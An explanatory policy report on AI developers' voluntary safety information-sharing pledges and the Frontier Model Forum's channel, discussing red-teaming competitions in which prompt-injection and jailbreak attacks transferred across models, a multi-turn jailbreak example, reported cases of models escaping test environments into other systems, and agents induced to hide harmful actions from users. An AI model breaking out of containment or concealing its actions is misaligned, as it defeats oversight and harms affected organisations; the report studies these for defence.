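# Voluntary information-sharing pledges among AI developers: what they can achieve and what limits them

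## What AI developers have promised to share

Voluntary information-sharing pledges are public, legally non-binding promises by companies that build advanced artificial intelligence (AI) to tell one another, and sometimes governments, about safety problems in their systems. These companies, known as frontier developers, train AI models at or near the current limit of capability. They are OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and a few others. The main pledges were made between July 2023 and November 2026. The topics they cover include ways of defeating a model's safeguards, abilities that could help someone cause mass harm and, in the newest pledge, incidents in which a developer loses control of a model.

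A developer that finds a safety problem can keep it quiet, tell its rivals, tell a government or publish it. Suppose its staff discover a jailbreak, a way of phrasing a request that gets a model to give answers it was trained to refuse. If they fix it and say nothing, their own users are safer, but any rival whose model has the same flaw stays exposed. If they tell the rivals, the rivals can fix it too, but they also learn something about how the developer's safeguards work and where they fail. If they tell a government, it can warn hospitals or power companies, but it can also open an investigation. If they publish, attackers can learn about the flaw as soon as defenders do. A pledge is an attempt to settle part of this choice before a developer finds a particular problem and has reasons to keep it quiet.

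### Sharing, reporting, response and near misses

The Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* separates three activities that people often run together. (The Frontier Model Forum, or FMF, is an industry non-profit. Its members are Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI.)

Information sharing is the continuing exchange of safety-relevant knowledge among developers, researchers, governments and civil society, so that everyone can learn and prevent harm. It doesn't require a triggering event. Incident reporting is a formal notice that a company sends to a designated authority within a set period after an event that meets set criteria. Companies usually send these notices because a law or an order requires them to, and the purpose is to keep the authority aware of how safe the industry is. Incident response is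 the work of containing an incident and recovering from it in real time. The affected company's technical, legal and security staff do most of that work, and forensic consultants or government agencies join them in serious cases.

A single event can call for response, reporting and sharing. According to Infosecurity Magazine, Anthropic has reported four cases in which its Claude models reached the internet from a test environment and then entered other organisations' systems without authorisation. In such a case, Anthropic would respond by cutting the model off, report by notifying whatever authority the law designates, and share by explaining to OpenAI and Google how the model got out, so that they can check their own test environments for the same gap.

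A near miss is an event that could have caused serious harm but did not. If a network filter had stopped Claude at the edge of the test environment, Anthropic would have had a near miss. The FMF expects many near misses, false positives and odd signals to fall below the threshold for a formal report, and it considers voluntary channels the better place for them. It also warns that very broad reporting duties could discourage companies from sharing early warnings at all. The FMF's members are the companies that such duties would bind, so they have an interest in keeping the duties narrow. If the law does leave near misses out, rivals will hear about them only when a company chooses to tell them, which makes the companies' voluntary pledges important.

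### Five pledges, 2023 to 2026

The Biden administration announced the White House commitments on 21 July 2023, with seven companies, and added eight more that September. The signatories agreed to "work toward information sharing among companies and governments" about safety risks, dangerous or emergent capabilities, and attempts to get around safeguards. The only firm promise in the paragraph explaining this commitment is that each company would "establish or join a forum or mechanism" for developing common standards. Such a forum "can facilitate" the sharing of information about new capabilities and threats, so a company could keep its promise by joining one whose members never shared any. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI announced the Frontier Model Forum five days after the July announcement. The companies intended the commitments to last until regulation on substantially the same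 issues came into force.

In May 2024, at a summit in Seoul hosted by the British and South Korean governments, sixteen companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. The group was wider than the American one and included Mistral AI from France, Samsung from South Korea and Zhipu AI from China. The commitments went no further than the 2023 text on information sharing between developers, and arguably less far. They include "to work toward information sharing" in a list of good practices, but do not specify who should receive the information, what it should cover or when sharing should begin.

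Most of the Seoul document concerns safety frameworks, the written policies in which a developer sets out which risks it would treat as intolerable and what it would do on approaching them. The signatories promised to be open with the public about how they carry these out, except where publishing details would increase risk or "divulge sensitive commercial information to a degree disproportionate to the societal benefit". Read strictly, the exception is narrow, because commercial sensitivity alone does not satisfy it. But the company does the weighing itself, and the commitments include no outside check on the result. A company should still share what it withholds from the public, in more detail, with "trusted actors" such as its home government, "as appropriate", though that clause does not mention rival developers.

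In March 2025 the six members of the Frontier Model Forum (FMF) signed a voluntary agreement to share information with one another about vulnerabilities in frontier models, threats to those models and "capabilities of concern". The FMF uses this last term for abilities that could cause large-scale harm, such as help with biological weapons.

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence came on 29 September 2026, signed by President Trump and the leaders of five AI developers and of Nvidia, which makes the chips on which most of them train their models. Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) explain in *AISN #83* that "super intelligence" is Trump's preferred term for AI in general. The signatories agreed to four layers of control inside each company. The company monitors its models in training and in use, an internal team checks that the monitoring works, an outside auditor checks it again, and an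 independent committee of the board oversees all of this. In the passages that appear in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026), that committee is to "oversee and receive reports" from the teams and the auditors, so the reports in the Accord go to each company's own directors.

Only one clause covers contact between the companies. Their leaders agreed to "meet regularly to establish standards and best practices", according to CBS News's *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"*. Sharing information about incidents is not mentioned in the long quotations printed by The Western Journal, or in the clause-by-clause summaries in National Law Review's *Trump's AI Accord* and Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026). Executives who meet regularly may well discuss what has gone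 wrong, but nothing in those clauses obliges them to. This gap is slightly odd, since three of the six companies had recent incidents to compare. Infosecurity Magazine points out that the wording on models that hack into systems followed a run of disclosures by Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI.

Trump called the Accord "morally binding", but National Law Review notes that it carries no penalties and names no supervising agency. Eastland (2026), in *Trump backs independent AI audits in shift toward stronger safety measures*, notes that the word "should" precedes the four layers. However, the signatories also declared that their companies "are committed to doing this".

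On 3 December 2026, officials and the companies set dates for parts of the accord, according to a White House statement reported in CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). By 31 December, each company is to form its internal team, hire its auditor and announce a process for putting the controls in place. By 31 January 2027, minimum internal standards are due and the companies "will aim to have" the board committee meet to review compliance. The announced dates do not cover the meetings on standards or any exchange of information between the companies.

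The fifth pledge is the Paris Call, for which President Emmanuel Macron of France brought signatories together on 9 November 2026. The French presidency published the text as Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026), and the Dutch government published it a day later as Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026). In it, developers "commit to disclose model capabilities, limitations, and known risks". The signatories also agree to publish the "non-sensitive" findings of their evaluations in a standard format, though the text does not specify who decides what counts as sensitive. They also agree to create a public repository, which "could" hold material such as stress-test results and protocols for red-teaming (deliberate attacks on a model to find its faults). Global News, in *Canada joins AI safety declaration but without 'teeth,' what can it do?*,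 sees some use in a common format because it would let outsiders compare models, whereas companies now issue cryptic warnings.

The third heading, which covers incidents, begins with a firm statement that developers, researchers and policy makers "are committed to" exchanging information, reporting problems and having systems that give early warning. The signatories then "recognize the value of" agreeing on how to classify incidents, sharing timely information about serious ones, and "exploring whether a cooperation mechanism would help". This information could be shared between companies and governments, between governments, or "between AI companies". The incidents they have in mind are serious cyber incidents, failures of control over AI, and "other material precursor signals of serious harm", a phrase broad enough to include near misses.

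The Paris Call is a small step forward because it is the first of the five pledges to name the exchange of incidents between developers. A signatory could meet its wording on this point by briefly exploring the question and concluding that no mechanism would help. Macron described the outcome more strongly in a post that Stanciuc (2026) reproduces in *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call*, writing that everyone had made commitments on three priorities, including better sharing of alerts after a serious incident. Only the opening words of the third heading support that description, not the detail underneath.

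Published lists of the signatories differ. Stanciuc counted six countries and ten companies, including the Japanese developer Sakana AI. The latest official list, which the Dutch government published on 10 November 2026, has nine countries and nine companies. It adds Japan, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom and omits Sakana AI. BetaKit's *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security* reports that the declaration remains open to new endorsements. This may explain the added countries, but it doesn't explain why Sakana AI is missing.

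| Pledge | Signatories | Who receives the information | What information | Wording on sharing | Exception or limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| White House commitments, July 2023 | Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI; eight more in September 2023 | Other companies and governments | Safety risks, dangerous capabilities, attempts to defeat safeguards | "work toward" sharing; firm promise to "establish or join" a forum | None in the sharing clause |
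| Seoul Frontier AI Safety Commitments, May 2024 | Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, G42, Google, IBM, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral AI, Naver, OpenAI, Samsung, Technology Innovation Institute, xAI, Zhipu AI | For sharing, nobody named; for safety frameworks, the public and "trusted actors" | For sharing, nothing named; otherwise, how each company carries out its framework | "work toward" sharing; firm promise of public transparency | Details that would increase risk, or reveal commercial information out of proportion to the public benefit |
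| FMF agreement, March 2025 | Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI | The other members | Vulnerabilities, threats, capabilities of concern | Agreement to share | Recipients may use it only for safety and security |
| White House Accord on Super Intelligence, September 2026 | Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI, xAI; President Trump | Each company's own board; for standards, the other signatories | Results of controls and audits; standards and best practices | "meet regularly" on standards; no reported clause on incidents | None reported |
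| Paris Call, November 2026 | Anthropic, Black Forest Labs, Cohere, Domyn, Hugging Face, Microsoft, Mistral AI, OpenAI, Synthesia; Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, Japan, the Netherlands, Norway, Sierra Leone, United Kingdom | For evaluation findings, the public; for incidents, companies and governments | Capabilities, limitations and known risks; evaluation findings; serious incidents and precursor signals | "commit to disclose" risks; "recognize the value of" sharing incidents | Publication covers "non-sensitive" findings only |

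### Firm verbs and weak ones

The promises differ in how well an outsider could tell, a year later, whether a signatory had kept them. An outsider can check whether a company has kept a promise to "establish or join a forum" or to hire an auditor by 31 December 2026. Where companies "commit to disclose" known risks, an outsider can check only in part, because anyone can see whether a company has published something but not what it knew and left out.

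A pledge to "work toward information sharing" is too vague to set a clear standard. A company could claim to have met it by describing one jailbreak to one competitor in three years or by sending its rivals a bulletin every morning. A pledge to "recognize the value of" information sharing is weaker still, because the signatory doesn't have to take any steps toward sharing.

In these five pledges, the firm verbs mostly apply to things a company does alone, such as publishing a framework, setting up a team or reporting to its board, while the weak ones apply to sharing information with rivals. The exception is the FMF agreement, which names both the recipients and the kinds of information. It is also the only one of the five that the companies made among themselves, without a government taking part. However, the FMF's account of the agreement lists the categories of information and the permitted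 uses but doesn't mention a minimum that a member has to contribute.

Critics of the Paris Call have focused on enforcement. CeSIA, a French AI safety group, said that it cannot be enforced, and Stanciuc adds that the text sets no shared limits on risk. Florian Martin-Bariteau, who directs the Centre for Law, Technology and Society at the University of Ottawa, told Global News that he did not object to anything in the statement, but that without regulators and people to follow up "it will never work", because earlier voluntary standards had not worked.

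That criticism fits the promises to disclose risks and to accept outside evaluation, which contain something to enforce. Even an inspector with full legal powers could not enforce the promise to exchange information about incidents, because the signatories have not agreed to report any particular kind of incident to anyone. Enforcement would help only after somebody had specified what a company must tell its rivals, and how soon.

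Membership is also incomplete, as only Anthropic and OpenAI signed all five pledges. Google and Meta signed the Accord but not the Paris Call, Microsoft did the reverse, and Amazon signed neither. Neither the United States nor China signed in Paris, although the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, took part in the discussions. If the Paris signatories build a mechanism for sharing information about incidents, it will start without Google, Meta and Amazon, which already belong to the FMF's agreement, and without xAI, which does not.

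## What shared safety information can achieve

One developer's finding helps another only if it reveals something about the other's models or users. It could do so in four ways. A weakness in one model may exist in others. An attacker whom one company bans may already have an account with a rival. A failure too rare for one company to notice may become noticeable when several companies combine their records. And other companies can reuse a test or a fix that one company has built. Researchers have measured how often weaknesses carry over between models, but support for the other three ways comes mostly from companies' own reports, arithmetic and argument.

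### Attacks that work on several models

The best measurements come from public competitions in which people try to break AI agents, models that act for a user by reading email, running code or using a browser. The usual attack is prompt injection, in which an attacker gives the agent instructions it should ignore. In indirect prompt injection, the instructions are in something the agent reads while it works, such as a web page.

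*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports on a competition run by the security company Gray Swan AI and backed by several frontier developers and the UK AI Security Institute. The 464 participants made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models, and 8,648 succeeded. Success rates ranged from 0.5% against Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% against Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro.

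The researchers then reran 2,679 of the successful attacks on all 13 models and two others. These included 44 attacks that had worked against Claude Opus 4.5, the most resistant model. Those 44 succeeded between 44% and 81% of the time against each of the other models. These rates are high, because attacks often fail when repeated, even against the model they first worked on.

Attacks found on vulnerable models seldom worked on well-defended ones. Of the attacks that worked on Qwen3 VL 235B, an Alibaba model, 0% worked on Claude Opus 4.5 and 1% on Claude Sonnet 4.5, although they succeeded 25% to 64% of the time on more vulnerable models. This suggests that a developer with a well-defended model can tell its rivals a lot about attacks but would learn rather little in return.

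Dziemian and colleagues point out that participants could see what worked on one model and adapt it for the next, which may inflate the rates. Most of the models also ran with their step-by-step reasoning switched off. The models date from 2025, so the exact percentages probably don't describe current models.

An earlier Gray Swan competition showed the same pattern. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) covers 1.8 million attack attempts against 22 models in March and April 2025. Attacks that beat the more resistant models tended to beat the less resistant ones, and models from the same developer tended to share weaknesses. Some of the attacks also worked on Gemini 2.5 Pro and OpenAI's o4-mini, which were not in the competition. The paper warns of "correlated failures", in which one attack could make many companies' systems fail together.

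However, weaknesses in one model don't always carry over to others. *APort Vault* (2026) tested whether attackers could get payment agents to make unauthorized transfers, and ran every attack against all 14 models. At the middle levels of the test, few of the 2,809 attacks succeeded. Ten single-message attacks succeeded, each against one model. Of the attacks that ran over several messages, 73 succeeded against at least one model, but 33 of these worked on only one and none worked on more than five. Getting a model to request a payment carried over to other models much more often than getting it to make the unauthorized transfer.

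A developer that hears of an attack on a rival's model has good reason to test its own, but can't assume that the attack will work. The test is easy if the rival shares the attack itself, and much harder if it shares only a general description.

### Attackers who use several providers

When a developer bans someone for misuse, the ban covers only that developer's service. According to OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025), the people the company bans increasingly appear to use more than one AI model. The clearest example is a covert influence operation, a campaign that spreads political messages while hiding who is behind them. OpenAI shut down the operation, which it called "A2Z", in 2024. In 2025 Anthropic published details of an operation it had stopped on Claude, which enabled OpenAI to link that operation to the actor behind A2Z.

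In that case, two frontier developers were dealing with the same attacker, and OpenAI learned this from the other developer's public report. A private channel might have been faster, but we can't tell from this case.

The other examples in that report are less certain. An operation that was probably Russian used ChatGPT to write prompts apparently meant for another company's video model. Chinese-language accounts asked ChatGPT about automating phishing (fraudulent messages that trick people into giving up passwords) with the Chinese model DeepSeek, but OpenAI could not confirm that they did so. Axios' *Foreign adversaries are using multiple AI tools to power hacks* (2025) summarised the pattern more firmly than OpenAI did, saying that attackers typically plan with ChatGPT and then carry out the plan with other models.

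A later case comes closer to that summary. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) describes a user with links to Chinese law enforcement who asked ChatGPT in October 2025 to help plan a smear campaign against the Japanese politician Sanae Takaichi. ChatGPT refused. About two weeks later, the same user asked it to polish a status report on what was clearly the same campaign, which had apparently gone ahead without ChatGPT's help. The user's reports also mentioned that the operators were running the Chinese models DeepSeek and Qwen on their own computers.

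Sometimes a developer can see the result of misuse but not the misuse itself. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) describes criminals who planned a mass attack using a flaw unknown to the software's maker. Google's analysts were highly confident an AI model had helped find and exploit the flaw, but they did not believe the model was Google's Gemini. If they are right, Google's logs contain no record of the work. Another provider's logs might, but Google can learn what they contain only if that provider shares the information.

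Developers do share some of this information. OpenAI says it gave industry partners technical clues about several of its 2025 cases. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) reports that the company did the same, "where appropriate", for cases between December 2025 and August 2026. One of Anthropic's cases involved a Russian espionage group that used Claude to rebuild its malicious software whenever security products detected it. Microsoft had already published a report on the group's technique for stealing data through hotel Wi-Fi, so each company had seen a different part of the operation.

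The companies chose to publish these cases because they were notable. The cases show that attackers, including some with state backing, use several providers. None of the reports gives the share of banned users who have accounts with other providers, so it is hard to say how much misuse a shared warning system would catch.

### Rare failures in pooled data

Some failures are so rare that a single developer could test for months without seeing one. Pooling test results helps because several developers together run more tests than any one of them. The numbers below are illustrative, not measured.

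Suppose a model fails in a particular way once in every 2,000 runs, where a run is one complete attempt at a task. The chance of seeing the failure at least once in *n* runs is 1 − (1 − 1/2,000)^*n*. A developer that makes 1,000 runs has about a 39% chance of seeing it. If six developers make 1,000 runs each and pool their results, the chance that the failure appears in the pool is about 95%. At 1,000 runs a month each, the average wait for the first failure would be two months for one developer and about ten days for the six together.

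This calculation assumes that all six models have the same failure at the same rate, that the runs are independent, and that someone recognises the failure when it happens. The table shows what happens when one of these assumptions is wrong.

| Situation | One developer, 1,000 runs | Six developers, 6,000 pooled runs |
|---|---|---|
| All the assumptions hold | 39% | 95% |
| Only two of the six models have the flaw | 39% if its model has the flaw, otherwise 0% | 63% |
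| All six run the same 1,000 tests, and the test alone decides whether the failure appears | 39% | 39% |
| Staff recognise one failure in ten | 5% | 26% |
| Staff notice a problem only after seeing it twice | 9% | 80% |

If only one model has the flaw, the other five developers' runs add nothing. The results of *APort Vault* suggest this can happen with some kinds of failure. Pooling also adds nothing if every developer runs the same tests and the failure depends only on the test, because the 6,000 runs amount to 1,000 different ones.

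The last row is the most favourable to pooling. A busy team may well dismiss one strange result as a glitch, but two similar results from different companies are harder to ignore. The second company can only connect them if it has heard about the first, so developers would need to share oddities they can't yet explain as well as failures they have already investigated.

The competition that Dziemian and colleagues studied offers some indirect support. For every model, the number of successful attacks rose roughly in proportion to the number of attempts, as it would if the failure rate stayed constant. But participants could reuse attacks that had worked, so many of those successes may repeat the same failure. The researchers also found one template that worked, with minimal changes, on nine models and in 21 of the 41 scenarios. One participant contributed all 63 attacks that used it. A developer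 looking only at attacks on its own models could have found the template, but would not have known how widely it worked.

But the competition tested deliberate attacks, not rare accidents in ordinary use, which may follow a different pattern.

### Shared tests and fixes

Testing whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon takes specialists, time and questions that are dangerous to publish. If developers each build their own test, they repeat the same work, and the one with the least money or interest is likely to build the worst test. In *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, Felstead (2025) argues that sharing methods and tests avoids this duplication and "raises the safety floor across the industry". He adds that joint testing can also find blind spots that only one developer has.

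Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues (2024), in *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development*, suggest another way information could raise the weakest developer's standard. If outsiders can check a developer's safety claims, a careless developer has more reason to invest in safety and copy what the others do. Private sharing between rivals is not enough for this, because a developer can ignore good advice given in confidence without anyone outside knowing.

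Some evidence suggests that the weakest developers could learn from others. In the 2026 competition, a model's capability was a poor predictor of how well it resisted attack. Gemini 2.5 Pro and the Chinese model Kimi K2 had similar scores on a hard science test, but attackers succeeded against Gemini nearly twice as often. Dziemian and colleagues conclude that the way a developer trains its models matters more than their raw ability. A more capable model won't necessarily be safer, but a developer can copy a better training method if someone explains it. Improvement can also be quick. When the researchers reran their successful attacks, 45% worked on Gemini 2.5 Pro and 16% on the newer Gemini 3 Pro, though they do not report whether Google had learned anything from its rivals.

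The competition also saved work. Gray Swan designed the scenarios once, with help from OpenAI, Anthropic, Amazon, Meta and the UK institute, and used them to test models from nine developers. The organisers released the testing software, without most of the attacks, so that other developers can use it.

The Frontier Model Forum (FMF) claims similar benefits for its members' agreement. Its *Progress Update* reports that members have exchanged collections of jailbreaks and improved safety protocols, and that the FMF has used the agreement to develop test datasets and guidance on requests that could serve either legitimate or harmful purposes in biology and cybersecurity. The FMF considers some of its material too sensitive to publish, so a developer could not simply download these resources. But the update gives no figures and doesn't name any model that became safer as a result.

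Sharing tests also has a drawback, as the table above shows. If every developer adopts the same test, they will all miss whatever it misses. It would be better for developers to share their tests and also keep running some of their own.

### What sharing cannot do

Those who receive a warning may not act on it. People in the American nuclear industry knew of the reactor fault behind the 1979 Three Mile Island accident before it happened. AI developers also leave known weaknesses unfixed, sometimes because they don't know how to fix them. Two of the three most successful types of attack in the 2026 competition had already appeared widely in published research. Another warning about them would probably have changed little. Dziemian and colleagues argue for redesigning the systems around a model so that untrusted text can't direct what an agent does, and that takes far more effort than reading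 a warning.

Sharing also doesn't uncover failures that nobody looks for. The breaches that AI models committed during testing in 2026 could not be shared until somebody noticed them. Users won't reliably notice failures either. In 32 of the 41 scenarios in the 2026 competition, an attack counted as a success only if the agent carried out the harmful action and hid it in its reply to the user. Someone who read only that reply would have had nothing to report. Companies therefore have to search their own logs for failures before they can share them.

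Sharing also does little about developers outside the group. When ChatGPT refused to plan the campaign against Takaichi, the operators carried on without it. Even if OpenAI had warned every other FMF member that day, the operators could still have run DeepSeek or Qwen on their own machines. These are open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, so no company can ban the user or read the logs. The FMF plans to try sharing information with companies outside its membership, starting with other frontier developers. That might improve those companies' next models, but it can't change copies that people already have.

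### Helping rivals and spreading dangerous knowledge

Shared safety information could also do harm by helping rivals build more capable models faster or by giving more people access to dangerous knowledge.

Sharing safety methods could plausibly speed up AI progress, because the methods are often useful for other things. Kolt and colleagues concede that techniques for making a model behave as intended are both a protection against risk and a capability. A method that makes a model follow its safety rules more reliably may also make it better at following a customer's instructions. And if a rival is holding back a release only because it lacks a safeguard, sharing that safeguard brings the release forward. Felstead is more hopeful, arguing that cooperation weakens the pressure to race because each developer becomes invested in the others' commitment to safety. He provides no measurements,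 and cooperation could either weaken or strengthen that pressure.

Some safety information is dangerous if it leaks. A collection of working jailbreaks would be very useful to an attacker who stole it. Anyone who reads a detailed report that a model can help with one step in making a weapon learns which model and which step. Each additional recipient is another place such material can leak from.

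Developers can limit both what they share and who receives it. Kolt and colleagues propose that details of how a developer builds its models should go only to governments. Information about risks, incidents (including near misses) and safeguards would also go to independent experts and to other developers that contribute information themselves. This would keep most commercial plans away from rivals. The approach works well for jailbreaks and incidents, which a developer can usually describe without explaining how it trained the model, but less well for training methods that improve both safety and performance. Kolt and colleagues do not offer a precise rule for separating safety information from performance information.

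Gray Swan applied limits of this sort to the results of its 2026 competition. It gave the British and American government institutes everything, and gave each participating developer the attacks on its own models and on open-weight ones. It released only 95 attacks to the public. These had worked on a Qwen model but on none of the closed models, which developers keep on their own servers. Outsiders are therefore unlikely to be able to use the published attacks against the major commercial services.

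They also remove some of the benefit. Under the rule as the paper states it, OpenAI would not receive the attacks that participants found on Claude Opus 4.5, although those were the most likely to work on OpenAI's models. The organisers could have shared them without revealing anything about how Anthropic trains Claude, but each additional recipient would have made a leak more likely. Developers may accept that risk for attacks on payment agents but not for anything that could help someone make a biological weapon. Some also have reason to distrust particular rivals. ThePrint reported that in 2026 Anthropic accused Alibaba of using more than 3,500 fraudulent accounts to copy Claude's abilities. Anthropic is unlikely to want Alibaba to receive the attacks, even though Alibaba's Qwen was among the models most vulnerable to attacks found on other models.

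## How the industry's own sharing channel works

The Frontier Model Forum (FMF) runs the main channel through which frontier developers privately exchange safety information. Its March 2025 agreement keeps the group small and restricts what recipients may do with the information, to reduce the risk of leaks and misuse by rivals.

Suppose Microsoft's staff find that a user can get the company's model to write working attack code by splitting the request into harmless-looking steps. They suspect that Google's and Anthropic's models have the same flaw, and they want to tell both companies.

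### Who takes part and what they can share

Only members of the Frontier Model Forum (FMF) could take part at first, according to its *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement* (28 March 2025). Microsoft could therefore use the channel to warn the other five members, but not xAI or Mistral AI. FMF executive director Chris Meserole told a subcommittee of the US House of Representatives on 4 June 2026 that all six members had joined this voluntary "side agreement" (*Testimony of Chris Meserole*). The phrase suggests a contract separate from FMF membership, which might make it easier to admit other companies later.

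The agreement covers three categories of information. Vulnerabilities are flaws that could undermine a model's safety, security or intended functioning. They include jailbreaks and data poisoning, in which an attacker plants harmful material in the training data. Threats are attempts to manipulate a model or gain unauthorised access to it, and members can share who the attackers might be, how they work and what technical traces they leave. Capabilities of concern include helping with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, carrying out cyberattacks, and acting without human direction.

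Microsoft's jailbreak is a vulnerability. If Microsoft found in its logs that a criminal group had used the jailbreak, information about the group would count as a threat. If the attack code was better than Microsoft had thought its model could write, that would be a capability of concern. Companies probably find capabilities of concern the most sensitive category, because rivals can learn from them what a model can do.

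The Frontier Model Forum deliberately kept the scope narrow. It argues that well-defined categories bring together the teams that work on a problem and give them information they can act on, whereas a vague mandate would send them too much material of little use. Meserole similarly told Congress that channels should put useful information ahead of volume.

However, the published categories do not mention incidents or near misses. The FMF wrote them before the 2026 cases in which AI models broke out of test environments and entered other organisations' systems. A developer could report the model's ability to break into systems as a capability of concern. It could perhaps report the gap in the test environment as a vulnerability, though the definition refers to flaws that affect models, and the gap was in the systems around the model. Other developers could learn a lot from an account of who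 noticed the breach, how long that took and why the alarms failed, but such an account does not clearly belong in any category.

### From the finder to the other members

The FMF spent about a year working with its members' experts and lawyers to define what companies could share and to set up what it calls "necessary legal protections". It says the resulting legal and technical arrangements keep the exchange secure and confidential, protect intellectual property and comply with antitrust law, which restricts cooperation between competitors. It has written protocols and policies for handling each category.

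Because the FMF has not published those protocols, outsiders cannot describe how the jailbreak gets to Google once Microsoft decides to share it. Microsoft might put it in a shared database or send it to FMF staff, who would then pass it on. A lawyer might check every item or only the difficult ones. Google might or might not learn that the jailbreak came from Microsoft. Companies may be more willing to admit flaws, and so share more, if their names stay off the reports.

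Before the agreement, the FMF held early briefings on work that members had published, including OpenAI's reports on misuse and several jailbreaks from Anthropic, and helped notify researchers at the other companies. This was a cautious start, because the companies had already chosen to make the findings public.

The agreement left some legal questions open. More than a year after the companies signed it, Meserole asked for clear guidance on what security information they may share under antitrust law and export controls, which restrict the transfer of sensitive technology to other countries. He also wanted the government to explain when information that companies voluntarily give it could become public.

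A recipient also needs to know how serious a finding is. In November 2026 the FMF published a draft method for rating jailbreaks that help with cyberattacks, described in *Introducing the FMF Jailbreak Rating Framework for Frontier Cyber Threats*. The method combines scores for how much capability a jailbreak unlocks, how wide a range of capabilities it affects, how easy it is to use and how easy it is to discover. Ferreira (2026), in *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains*, likens it to CVSS, the scoring system security teams use to rank flaws in ordinary software.

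The FMF does not present this method as part of the sharing agreement, but the two would work well together. If Microsoft gave its jailbreak a high rating, Google's security team would know to look at it before less serious ones. Both companies would have to rate the same jailbreak in roughly the same way, and the FMF is still testing whether different assessors do so. It is accepting public comments until 21 December 2026. Anthropic published its own draft severity scale earlier in the year, hoping that developers and governments could describe jailbreaks in the same terms.

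### What recipients may do with the information

The agreement permits nine uses of shared information, all tied to safety and security. The table lists each use with an invented example of what Google could do with Microsoft's jailbreak.

| Permitted use | What it covers | What Google could do |
|---|---|---|
| Threat detection and security | Detecting threats and profiling attackers | Look for accounts that send the same sequence of requests |
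| Safe development of models | Changes that close known safety gaps, including training on artificially generated examples | Generate similar sequences and train Gemini to refuse them |
| Incident response | Plans for dealing with safety and security incidents | Decide in advance who acts if the jailbreak spreads online |
| Model evaluations | Automated safety tests and red-teaming | Add the jailbreak to the tests for each new model |
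| Safeguards | Defences against known methods of attack | Add a filter that reads the whole conversation, not each message alone |
| Safety research | Research that promotes responsible development and independent evaluation | Study why a model misses the purpose of a request spread over many messages |
| Safety guidance | Internal policies and compliance procedures | Change the rules on when a team may release a model |
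| Monitoring and detection systems | Systems that spot odd behaviour, unauthorised access or misuse | Alert staff when a conversation is building towards attack code |
| Vulnerability assessments | Finding and fixing flaws in the company's own systems | Check whether coding tools built on Gemini have the flaw |

These rules would stop Google from using Microsoft's report to advertise Gemini as the safer product, or to train Gemini to write better attack code. They work well for jailbreaks, which have few uses apart from attacking or defending models.

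Limits on how members use shared information work less well for capabilities of concern. Suppose Anthropic tells the other members that its model can find unknown software flaws when run in a particular way. OpenAI may use this to design a safety test, but its engineers now also know that the method works, and they can't forget it when they return to building models. Even an honest company would find it hard to keep the two uses apart. Safety research is also a broad category that overlaps with work on performance.

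In its public descriptions, the FMF does not mention any audit of how members use what they receive, or any penalty for misuse. A member that suspected a rival of breaking the rules would have little evidence beyond the rival's later products. It could stop sharing, which may be the strongest sanction available in a voluntary scheme.

### What members say came of it

In February 2026, after almost a year of sharing, the Frontier Model Forum reported that members had shared information in all three categories. It used this information to help develop guidance and test datasets on dual-use prompts. A request to check a network for weaknesses, for example, could come from the network's owner or from someone planning to break in.

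The FMF's claims have become stronger. In February, it said shared information had "supported firms' efforts" to make their models safer. In May, it said the information had "led to concrete safety and security improvements across member firms". The May brief doesn't describe any of these improvements or say which models they affected. In June, Meserole testified that the FMF had allocated more than $10 million in research funding, but gave no figures for the sharing channel.

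The February update also included a plan to say more about the dual-use resources later in the year. In September, the Frontier Model Forum's *Publications* listed no title on the subject.

The FMF is planning a pilot with companies outside its membership, but the September list of publications includes no announcement that an outside company has joined. The FMF is also exploring how to share information with governments, and would like to use the channel to distribute safety tools that are too sensitive to publish.

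Adding governments would be more delicate, because members may share less if what they tell one another can lead to regulatory action. The Frontier Model Forum (FMF) has tried to keep its information-sharing separate from regulation. In slides for a May 2026 workshop at NIST, the US standards agency, it stated that it "is not involved in mandatory incident reporting". Many developers already have separate voluntary arrangements with the US government, including with the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department body that tests frontier models. Meserole urged Congress to strengthen these channels instead of creating new ones.

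### What outsiders cannot check

The Frontier Model Forum's page about the channel, *FMF Information Sharing*, links to only three documents: the 2025 announcement, the February update and the May brief. None of them includes the text of the agreement, the number of findings members have shared, the time a warning takes to reach other members or the amount each member contributes. Felstead had already noted in 2025 that few details were public.

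The public record doesn't show whether all six companies exchange warnings every day or one company supplies nearly all of them. It also doesn't show whether Microsoft's hypothetical jailbreak would reach Google in an hour or a month.

The FMF has good reason to keep the jailbreaks secret, but it could release totals without much risk. If it announced that members had shared 140 vulnerabilities in a year, typically within three days of discovery, an attacker would learn nothing useful. Figures for each company would be more awkward to release, because people might take a high number as a sign of weak models when it could equally result from honest reporting.

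Outside testing can't fill this gap. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard*, from the research group FAR.AI, reports on the same attacks run against four frontier models in 2026. The testers found hundreds of reliable jailbreaks for the two weakest models and none for the two strongest, but we can't tell from these results whether the developers of the weak models had received warnings.

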